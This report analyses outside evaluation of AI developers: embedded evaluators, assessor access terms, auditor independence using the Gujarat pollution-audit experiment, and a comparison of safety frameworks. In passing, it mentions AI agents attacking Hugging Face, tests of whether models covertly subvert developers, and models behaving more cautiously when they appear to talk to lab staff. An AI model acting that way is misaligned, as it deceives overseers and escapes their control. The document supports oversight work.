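An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access close to an employee's and can look into things the company did not think to show. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had such access. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

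This arrangement is separate from the 11-week study and gives METR stronger publication rights. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

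It is not yet clear how narrow the categories are in practice. Much of what Anthropic removed from the November study concerned the causes of its faster progress. If a future report from the embedded team relies on similar evidence, Anthropic will have to argue that the evidence falls within one of the agreed categories or let METR publish it.

Anthropic is building three tiers of access for outside evaluators:

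1. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish.
2. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
3. Those in the highest tier have access like an employee's and similar publication rights to the middle tier. METR is the only one so far.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. It has published a pilot review of the corresponding chapter in the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after this review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

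Anthropic compares METR to the bank examiners whom regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. Like those examiners, METR has daily access, but it is in the building because Anthropic invited it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this access can include source code, unfinished models, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

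The terms vary a great deal between the four. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them at length.

| Assessor | Question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, records of flagged behavior and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
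| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did existing tests miss? | Versions of the model from that run, records of its behavior and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Are OpenAI's alignment tests good enough, and do they cover enough? | Six weeks; selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents and researchers | Findings, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
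| Goodfire | What is happening inside models as they train? | Researchers placed at OpenAI, using Goodfire's tools to examine the models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some findings also public |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for good results. METR can choose what to investigate within the agreed run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on an agreement about its scope. Transluce and OpenAI plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, in which Transluce would examine how test results affect decisions to release a model.

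Apollo has the most detailed published terms. It will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI limits access to agreed models, periods and questions. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavorable.

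The most important rule may be that Apollo cannot publish what staff tell it in conversation unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If an approved engineer mentioned that her team had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo could look for the missing week in the monitoring records, but only if that week fell within the agreed period. If OpenAI refused to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

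Critics quickly pointed out that OpenAI's four outside assessors do not work the way employees do. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, notes that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Her count may be too low, since Transluce is also promised contact with researchers under the terms thezvi quotes, but she is right that access is limited. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would deter most people with something awkward to report.

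Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasts the terms of OpenAI's assessment with METR's October proposal, under which assessors would ideally have access to code and infrastructure similar to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI's assessors can ask to speak to staff other than those listed. OpenAI says that embedded assessments have no common standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

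The assessments are still useful because they address important questions. Apollo's six people and four months also compare well with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which three researchers had six days on site in total. But as thezvi notes, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce's planned work in 2027 would come closest to doing so.

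### How much assurance do these reviews give?

Miles Brundage and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell a brief test from a deep investigation. Auditors see more and take less on trust at each higher level. At level 1, they examine a system for a limited time. At level 4, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole organization, since a safe model can come from a company with poor security or careless managers.

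METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol seems to belong at level 1. Its reviews of Anthropic's documents seem to belong there too, because a company that wanted to mislead METR could have withheld damaging evidence. METR acknowledged after its 2025 pilot that its methods would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review.

The assessments at OpenAI by Apollo, METR and Transluce also look like level 1, because each has a limited scope and OpenAI has a say in what the assessors see. Their access is unusually good for that level, though. Goodfire's work is hard to place on the scale because it mainly helps OpenAI's researchers improve their models.

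METR's 11-week study probably went beyond level 1 in depth, but it covered only one question at one company. The embedded team at Anthropic has the best chance of reaching a higher level, because it can follow up on surprises and watch how the company behaves between reports. It is still far from level 4, because METR cannot examine model architecture and relies on systems that Anthropic runs to observe the company.

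## Can a reviewer chosen and paid by the developer be independent?

Outside reviewers have a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks them to be, because the developer chooses them, may pay them, and decides whether to invite them back. Anthropic, for example, could withdraw its invitation to METR's embedded team.

### When honesty pays

Suppose a reviewer finds a serious flaw and has to decide whether to report it plainly or play it down. Four quantities matter:

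- *V* is the value of the future work that a lenient report would protect;
- *p* is the probability that an adverse report would lose that work;
- *q* is the probability that somebody catches a lenient report;
- *L* is what the reviewer loses if that happens.

A reviewer loses *pV* on average by reporting honestly and *qL* by reporting leniently. A reviewer who cares only about these losses will therefore be honest if *qL* > *pV*.

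Suppose, for illustration, that *V* is $1 million and *p* is 0.5, so honesty costs $500,000 on average. If *q* is only 0.1, *L* must exceed $5 million before honesty pays. A small evaluator may not have $5 million to lose, and threatening to take more than it has would not deter it further. Changing the other quantities may be easier. Raising *q* to 0.5 would reduce the required loss to just over $1 million. With *q* still at 0.1, lowering *p* to 0.05 would reduce it to just over $500,000.

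Future work with a developer can be valuable to a reviewer even if it is unpaid. A nonprofit may need access to unreleased models for its research, and an individual evaluator may hope for a job at the developer. The condition also leaves out conscience. Many reviewers would report a danger even if it hurt their own prospects, but a safety program shouldn't depend on always finding such people.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

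The best evidence on this problem comes from environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to file an audit every year, and each plant hires and pays its own auditor. The system had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees, the regulator recertified each team every two years, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An audit firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

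Plants nevertheless reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state regulator at 473 plants. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

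1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks.

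Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the repeat checks found 59% over it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Average emissions from plants under the new system also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

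Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Changing the auditors' incentives should also have done little if the whole problem were the one raised in psychology, that people deeply involved in a client's interests cannot be impartial even when they try.

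The experiment is strong evidence that how a client hires and pays auditors affects what they report, because it was large and randomized and measured pollution as well as examining paperwork. It is much weaker evidence about which changes mattered, because the researchers introduced them together. One change was a fee almost twice the usual price, which may have helped by giving auditors more to lose. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, where repeat checks found only 14%.

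Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, found similar evidence in credit ratings. They compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, where one agency charged the companies and the other charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake, as the condition would predict for a larger *V*.

### Which features could work for AI?

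| Feature in Gujarat | Effect on the incentive | Version for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Lowers *p*, since the client cannot drop a harsh auditor | An outside body draws the reviewer from an approved list | Few organizations are qualified |
| Central pool | Stops the client from using the fee as a reward or threat | Developers pay into a fund that pays all reviewers | Somebody independent has to run the fund |
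| Repeat checks | Raises *q* | A second team repeats a fifth of the tests on the same version of the model | Judgments are harder to repeat than measurements |
| Accuracy pay | Rewards honesty directly | A bonus for finding planted flaws | Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones |

The central pool looks easiest to copy. Developers could pay into it in proportion to their revenue or computing power. The pool would have to pay reviewers enough for thorough work, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

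Random assignment needs a larger supply of reviewers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. If only five organizations could review biological risks, and two of them had contracts with the developer and another was busy, only two would be left to choose from. A developer could get part of the benefit by letting someone outside management choose the reviewer. At Anthropic, management selects the reviewers of a Risk Report and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approves them. The company could instead have the Trust select and management approve, without finding any new evaluators.

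Repeat checks work better for measurements than for judgments. A second team can remeasure how often a filter fails if the developer has kept the exact version of the model. But a conclusion that risk is "low" is a judgment, and honest experts can disagree about it, as METR's own staff did about parts of the evidence at Anthropic.

Planted flaws would help check reviews that are hard to repeat. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, the fund could plant a model trained to have a hidden fault, or records with an obvious gap. If each review had a one-in-five chance of containing such a flaw, a reviewer who approved everything would have a 67% chance of being caught within five reviews (1 − 0.8⁵).

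The Gujarat auditors could take their own samples from a chimney, but an AI reviewer usually has to ask the developer for the model and the records. Choosing reviewers at random and paying them from a central fund wouldn't help much if the developer could give worse access to a reviewer it disliked, so the developer would have to give the same access to whichever reviewer was chosen.

### Anthropic's rules on conflicts of interest

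Anthropic still chooses and pays its reviewers, but it tries to pick people who can resist the pressure this creates. Its policy excludes any organization with a financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers and everyone above them in their organization also may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. Close relationships include those with family, romantic partners and housemates.

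Anthropic also wants reviewers with reasons to be candid. It would avoid, for example, a team whose income and standing "depend entirely" on repeat work from AI developers. This addresses *V* directly, but "entirely" is a weak test, since an evaluator that earned 90% of its income from AI developers could pass. The policy doesn't specify whether a contract for other work counts as a financial interest, or mention reviewers who used to work at Anthropic or want to.

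These rules cover external reviews of Risk Reports. Anthropic sets no such rules for the third party that is supposed to check its procedures about once a year, although that reviewer would decide whether Anthropic had kept its promises.

### Unpaid and commercial reviewers

METR refused payment for investigating the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. That removes the fee from *V* but leaves the value of future access, which is now considerable because METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR would also lose a lot if it were caught being lenient, since its influence depends on people believing it.

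METR's history with Anthropic is somewhat reassuring about *p*. METR sharply criticized Anthropic's evidence in May 2026, and in October Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. But METR had agreed each time that the risk was low. It has not told Anthropic that a model is too dangerous to release, so nobody knows how the company would react.

Commercial evaluators are not always in a worse position. A large firm with hundreds of clients can afford to lose one developer, and a scandal could drive away the others. But the firm may also sell that developer services worth much more than the safety review. The consulting firm Accenture owns Faculty, which works with Anthropic on testing. If a parent company has, say, $50 million of other business with a developer, an adverse report from a $1 million review puts $51 million at risk. Readers would need to know about the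 whole business relationship to judge the review.

### Limits on publication

A developer can weaken the reviewer's incentive to be honest by redacting the report, even without pressuring the reviewer. If outsiders cannot see the evidence, they cannot tell a lenient conclusion from a fair one, so *q* falls.

When Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he said Anthropic would keep the right to redact sensitive material but would not redact a finding simply because it was unfavorable. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes two skeptics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks a proposal that begins by reserving the right to redact has already failed on safety. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial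 question, not a technical one."

Chiodo goes too far, because a report that explained how to get past a model's filters would be dangerous to publish in full. Edwards's point is harder to answer, since a developer can usually find a commercial reason to remove an embarrassing detail. For formal reviews of its Risk Reports, Anthropic asks the reviewer to state publicly whether any redaction is material to a disagreement between them, so readers know where to be suspicious. A third party allowed to read the full text could also decide whether the redaction was justified.

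### Closeness and the shortage of staff

A different problem with embedded evaluators is that they may come to like the people they are judging. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and become almost friends with the people they should criticize. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." But Chiodo also told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, since a million documents can be as useless as none. Evaluators who keep their distance may never hear about problems that the staff discuss openly among themselves.

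Working inside the company may also affect the test results. Researchers at Transluce kept the tasks the same but varied whom a model appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee. An evaluator who works under an employee's identity might therefore see slightly better behavior than a customer would, and should repeat some tests under other identities.

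Rotating evaluators would limit the friendships, but it would require more people than the field seems to have. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. METR's team of six at Anthropic is unlikely to cover every role. Developers also want to hire people with these skills.

Good evaluators are scarce, which gives them some bargaining power. A developer that dropped METR after a harsh report would struggle to find a credible replacement, which lowers *p*. But scarcity also makes random assignment and repeat checks difficult. If METR had a blind spot, it might miss the same problem at several companies.

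### Would professional standards help?

The White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. One of her examples is a firm that helps design a company's controls and then gives them a favorable report. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent checks on the reviewers' work.

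The article discloses that Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Her firm would probably gain customers if accreditation became the norm, while a small research nonprofit might find getting accredited expensive. She acknowledges that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to judge every part of an AI system, and that costs have to stay manageable for smaller developers.

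Her criticism of the accord is sound whatever her interest in it, and a disclosure rule would deal with cases like Accenture's. Accreditation is a less convincing remedy for dependence, because Gujarat's auditors were already qualified and certified, yet they falsified more than a quarter of their readings while the plants chose and paid them. Of her proposals, independent checks come closest to what the experiment tested, provided the checker repeats some of the work instead of only reading the file.

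### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even a reviewer with no reason to be lenient depends on what the developer's staff are willing to say. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. On 8 October, the three published a letter to the company's safety leadership and their own accounts of what had happened.

Two of them link their dismissal to contact with outside evaluators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports Balesni's claim that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak had been the technical contact when METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI objected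 to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he added that talking to METR was his job. He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had needed the access for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

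OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that their mishandling of sensitive information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside researchers.

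Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but this mainly reflects OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI's wording suggests that contact with evaluators was at least part of its complaint. The two sides seem to disagree about whether that contact broke the rules and whether it was the real reason for the dismissals.

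The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the case to pull back from METR. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI announced an agreement with METR, though for a narrower investigation than METR had proposed. The researchers also feared that colleagues would become afraid to speak, which is harder to check from outside. An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same, so the safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI has good reason to keep the details of individual cases private, but it could publish the rule it says the researchers broke and list what staff may tell an evaluator without asking first.

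## How do the published safety frameworks compare?

OpenAI's dispute with three former researchers depended partly on internal rules that outsiders have not read. Safety frameworks are public, so anyone can check which duties a developer has put in writing and how firmly it has worded them.

### Seven developers side by side

In the table, C marks a commitment, I an intention and S silence. A plain statement that the company does or will do something counts as a commitment. Statements that use "may," "intends to" or "considers" count as intentions.

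The rows for Anthropic and OpenAI are based mainly on the companies' own documents. Those for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are based mostly on a comparison that the Future of Life Institute made in late 2025. If a provision is missing from these rows, the Institute did not record it. The rows for Microsoft and Amazon are based on METR's December 2025 summary, which groups all oversight under the heading of accountability. A dash marks anything the summary does not list separately.

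| Developer and version | Named officer | Disclosed training | Internal audit | External review | Board role | Staff reporting | Condition for stopping | Changing the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (8 July 2026) | C: one officer | S | C: regular internal review | C: yearly check of procedures, and review of some Risk Reports; I: review of the rest | C: approves policy changes, hears of release decisions | C: anonymous or named, choice of recipient | C: delay in two situations that depend on rivals; I: elsewhere | C: board approves after consulting the Trust |
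| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (15 April 2025) and Frontier Governance Framework (28 May 2026) | C: a group, not one person | C: one sentence | C: compliance reviews, yearly assessment | I: experts on safety; C: security audits | C: committee can reverse decisions | C: company tracks and investigates reports | C: no release at High without safeguards, halt at Critical until standards exist | C: legal staff run the process, board committee sees major changes |
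| Google DeepMind, 3.0 (22 September 2025), updated April 2026 | S | S | S | I: may share findings with outside bodies | S | S | C: safeguards before release past a Critical misuse level | C: update at least yearly |
| Meta, 1.1 (14 July 2025) | S | S | S | I: outsiders can test openly released models | S | S | C: stop development if it cannot reduce a critical risk | I: periodic updates |
| xAI (20 August 2025) | C: an owner for each risk | S | S | I: third-party review of compliance | S | C: to government, about imminent threats | I: may restrict or shut down systems | I: publish updates |
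| Microsoft (compared December 2025) | – | – | – | – | – | – | C: halt release or development | I: periodic updates |
| Amazon (compared December 2025) | – | – | – | – | – | – | C: halt release | I: periodic updates |

OpenAI's row needs two documents because the better-known Preparedness Framework leaves out parts of the company's program. OpenAI (2026) calls it the foundation of its approach in the Frontier Governance Framework, which also covers less severe harms. The Frontier Governance Framework's threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, far below the Preparedness Framework's bar for severe harm. It also has tiers, most of them exploratory, for loss of control over a model.

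The table has no row for any Chinese developer. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai reported a safety staff of 20 to 30 technical employees and a written policy of notifying a regulator when tests show that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold, but outsiders cannot read the policy and so cannot compare it with others.

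### Which elements are common and which are rare

METR looked for nine elements in twelve published frameworks, marked each as present or absent, and quoted passages from the texts.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| Terms for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
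| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

The seven developers compared here do better than the twelve as a whole. All seven have thresholds, security measures for model weights, and conditions for halting a release. But METR found no conditions for halting development in Amazon's or xAI's framework. Promising to withhold a finished model does little about the dangers of having one, because the model can still be stolen and the developer's own agents can misbehave long before any customer uses them. METR also found nothing in xAI's framework about drawing out a model's full abilities or about how often to test.

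The elements that few frameworks include are mostly those that would let someone check or overrule management. Of the five developers with full rows in the table, only Anthropic makes one person responsible for the whole framework, and only Anthropic and OpenAI describe a role for the board. Staff training appears once, in OpenAI's sentence about insider threats.

Internal audit is rarer than the table suggests. The Future of Life Institute compared the frameworks with the European Union's code of practice, under which developers should have someone, such as a chief audit executive, assure the board that risk processes are adequate. The Institute's entries for the five companies list nobody in that role. The audits it found at Anthropic and OpenAI concern security. Anthropic's earlier policy, for example, recommended testing a sample of security controls. An auditor could confirm that all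 of those controls work without learning whether a bad test result had reached the people deciding on a launch.

One likely reason for the pattern is that technical safeguards don't limit the chief executive's authority. An auditor who reports to the board can embarrass the chief executive, while a filter only makes the product slightly worse. Imitation may matter too, since developers have been more willing to copy one another's assessment methods than one another's limits on management. OpenAI acknowledges in the Preparedness Framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped inform its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

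### Similar words, different duties

Anthropic "will commission" an outside review of its procedures about once a year. OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" the views of outside experts on risks and safeguards. Going two years without consulting an outsider would therefore break Anthropic's policy but not OpenAI's. But the procedural review is the shallower of Anthropic's two checks, and for most full reviews of its Risk Reports the company promises only to "work toward a practice."

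Meta's version of external review depends on its business decision about whether to release a model openly. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta reasons that open release lets independent experts assess its models. Sixteen days after the date of Meta's safety framework, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would be "careful about what we choose to open source." Models that Meta keeps closed don't get this form of review, and the Institute found no audit in the framework to replace it.

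The companies also differ in what they promise to review. Anthropic reviews how it carries out its policy, but only "regularly." OpenAI sets a 12-month deadline for assessing its governance framework, but that assessment mainly covers whether the document is adequate and needs updating. OpenAI checks whether staff follow the document through "ongoing legal and compliance reviews," with no stated interval. An ideal rule would set a 12-month deadline for reviewing how the policy is carried out.

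A company can escape any other duty in its framework by rewriting the framework, so the rules for changing it matter. Anthropic's board has to approve a change, and the company has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect. At OpenAI, seven kinds of people or bodies may propose a change to the governance framework, including the Head of Preparedness and the Safety Advisory Group, and the legal department oversees the process. Material changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee "for oversight," which may mean less than approval. OpenAI has 30 days after a change to publish it with its reasons, so it could work under a weaker rule for a month before anyone outside knew.

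xAI combines the most exact thresholds with some of the loosest verbs. METR notes that xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the twelve, but xAI describes them as thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize." METR counted xAI among the developers with conditions for halting a release. The Future of Life Institute concluded that a bad result might not automatically stop a deployment. Two careful readers evidently disagreed about whether xAI had made a promise.

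### When would they stop?

Nearly all the frameworks include some condition for stopping, but the conditions leave different escapes.

OpenAI's rule to halt development at its Critical tier is the bluntest, but OpenAI writes the standard its safeguards must meet, so it decides when the halt ends.

Meta says that it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk. But in the passage that METR quotes, Meta defines its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On one reading, a model that helps terrorists no more than a rival's existing model does would not uniquely enable the scenario, so it would never reach the threshold. Anthropic requires its board's approval before it relies heavily on that kind of comparison, while Meta may have built the comparison into the threshold itself.

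Anthropic commits to delay in two situations when it has, or will soon have, a model past its threshold for automated research. If it has a clear lead over its competitors, it delays until it can make a strong argument for safety. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that kind of argument, it delays until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

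There is a large gap between these two situations. Suppose Anthropic has three close rivals, two careful and one reckless. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, and the second does not apply because one rival is reckless. Anthropic would then have no duty to delay, although it says it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases that the two promises do not cover. Because one reckless competitor is enough to create this gap, it is the most likely situation in a crowded industry. Anthropic's argument against stopping alone is serious, but it leaves the company without a firm rule when commercial pressure is strongest.

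Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap fits neither the C nor the I of the table. It lists goals for security, alignment and other work, which the company describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments." Anthropic promises to grade its own progress and to try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot reach it. In April 2026, it announced that it had met two of the goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how keeping data differently could improve its safeguards. Anthropic can miss a goal without breaking a promise, but it has to disclose the miss in its next Risk Report, so the roadmap binds the company a little more than an intention would.

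### The AI Safety Index

For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks AI experts to grade companies on the American school scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F nothing. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies. The Institute gave them these grades:

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
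| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Safety frameworks account for only four of the index's 37 indicators. Ten cover information sharing and nine cover harms that models already cause, so the overall grade is a poor guide to the quality of a framework. For example, xAI's framework earned a better grade than Z.ai's or Alibaba's, but both companies did better than xAI overall.

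Expert graders can identify differences that METR's marks cannot show. METR found accountability provisions in every framework it examined, whereas the index gives Anthropic a B for governance and Google DeepMind a C-. But the grades depend on the graders. When OpenAI's grade falls from C+ to C, the company may have become less careful, the panel may have become stricter, or the score may have moved slightly across a boundary. Differences as small as the 0.01 points between Z.ai and Alibaba are not meaningful.

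Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the Institute's finding that the largest companies had weakened key safety promises while their models grew more powerful. The changes to Anthropic's policy fit that description. Meta, by contrast, rose from sixth place to fourth.

### What developers have rewritten since

Both METR's count and the Institute's late-2025 comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. That version still contained a general commitment not to go ahead without adequate safeguards, which Anthropic has since replaced with commitments for the two situations that depend on competitors. METR would probably still mark conditions for halting development as "present" in version 3.4, because it contains some. A method that records only whether a policy contains such conditions can therefore miss the most important change a developer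 makes.

Smaller promises also changed. The Institute recorded that under version 2.2, Anthropic would notify the U.S. government if a model needed stronger protections than the second safety level. The eight governance commitments in version 3.4 don't include this notice. But version 3.4 and its recent predecessors let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews, a power the older scores could not reflect.

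Even the July index was soon out of date. The day after Axios reported its results, version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework took effect. It was the company's fifth version in less than five months. Anthropic had previously promised to share the unredacted Risk Report with every employee with regular clearance, but the new version reduced this to at least 200 employees. The company explained that it was growing and that some material was too sensitive to share so widely.

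Google DeepMind also updated its framework in April 2026, after the Institute and METR had compared version 3.0. OpenAI's main document has lasted longer, despite the rewrite that Constantin reported in August. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is working on a framework to codify the practice. This is still only an intention, but a commitment in those terms would cover more of the development process than the conditions in most current frameworks do.

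### Do the scores measure conduct?

The main objection to all these comparisons is that they grade documents. A company can ignore an excellent framework, or make large internal changes without revising the text. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Reading the Preparedness Framework could not have settled the question, because its text was the same before and after the reported change.

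Published frameworks can also make a company look worse than it is. The Institute found no reporting channel in Google DeepMind's framework, but when the Institute asked separately, Google DeepMind described the firmest deadlines for handling whistleblowers' reports. OpenAI's framework says only that the company "may" use outside experts, but ITPro reported that OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors by November 2026. Anthropic has let in embedded evaluators, although its policy does not require them.

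Scores may also become less informative once companies care about them. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and that 80% of careful developers but only 40% of careless ones include a rule for stopping in their frameworks. A developer with the rule then has about a 67% chance of being careful, up from 50%. If a well-known index starts to reward the rule and every developer adds it, the chance falls back to 50%. Accountability provisions may already no longer help distinguish careful developers from careless ones, since all twelve frameworks METR reviewed include them.

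Defenders of the scores reply that nobody can audit an unwritten duty. Anthropic's first-year review supports them, because the company could not have admitted to late tests if its policy had set no deadline. When a policy requires reviews only "regularly," there is no date after which one is late. Employees and outside reviewers also depend on written commitments. Anthropic's reporting channel for employees covers breaches of the policy, and outside reviewers can describe a bad practice but cannot call it a breach unless the company had promised something better.

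Many of the written duties in these frameworks are too loose to audit, though the reply is right about what a written duty makes possible. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, which has no test that OpenAI could clearly fail. Precision also puts a developer at a disadvantage, since one that had never set a deadline would have had no missed deadline to admit.

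A more useful score would give credit for a promise only if someone could name the record that would show a breach. Anthropic's promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months would qualify, because the dates are on its website. Its promise to give at least 200 employees the full report would also qualify, though only someone with access to internal records could check it. Meta's promise to stop development would not qualify until Meta explained how it decides that a risk cannot be reduced. A year later, scorers could count how many of those promises each company had kept.

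## Which parts of these programs are required by law?

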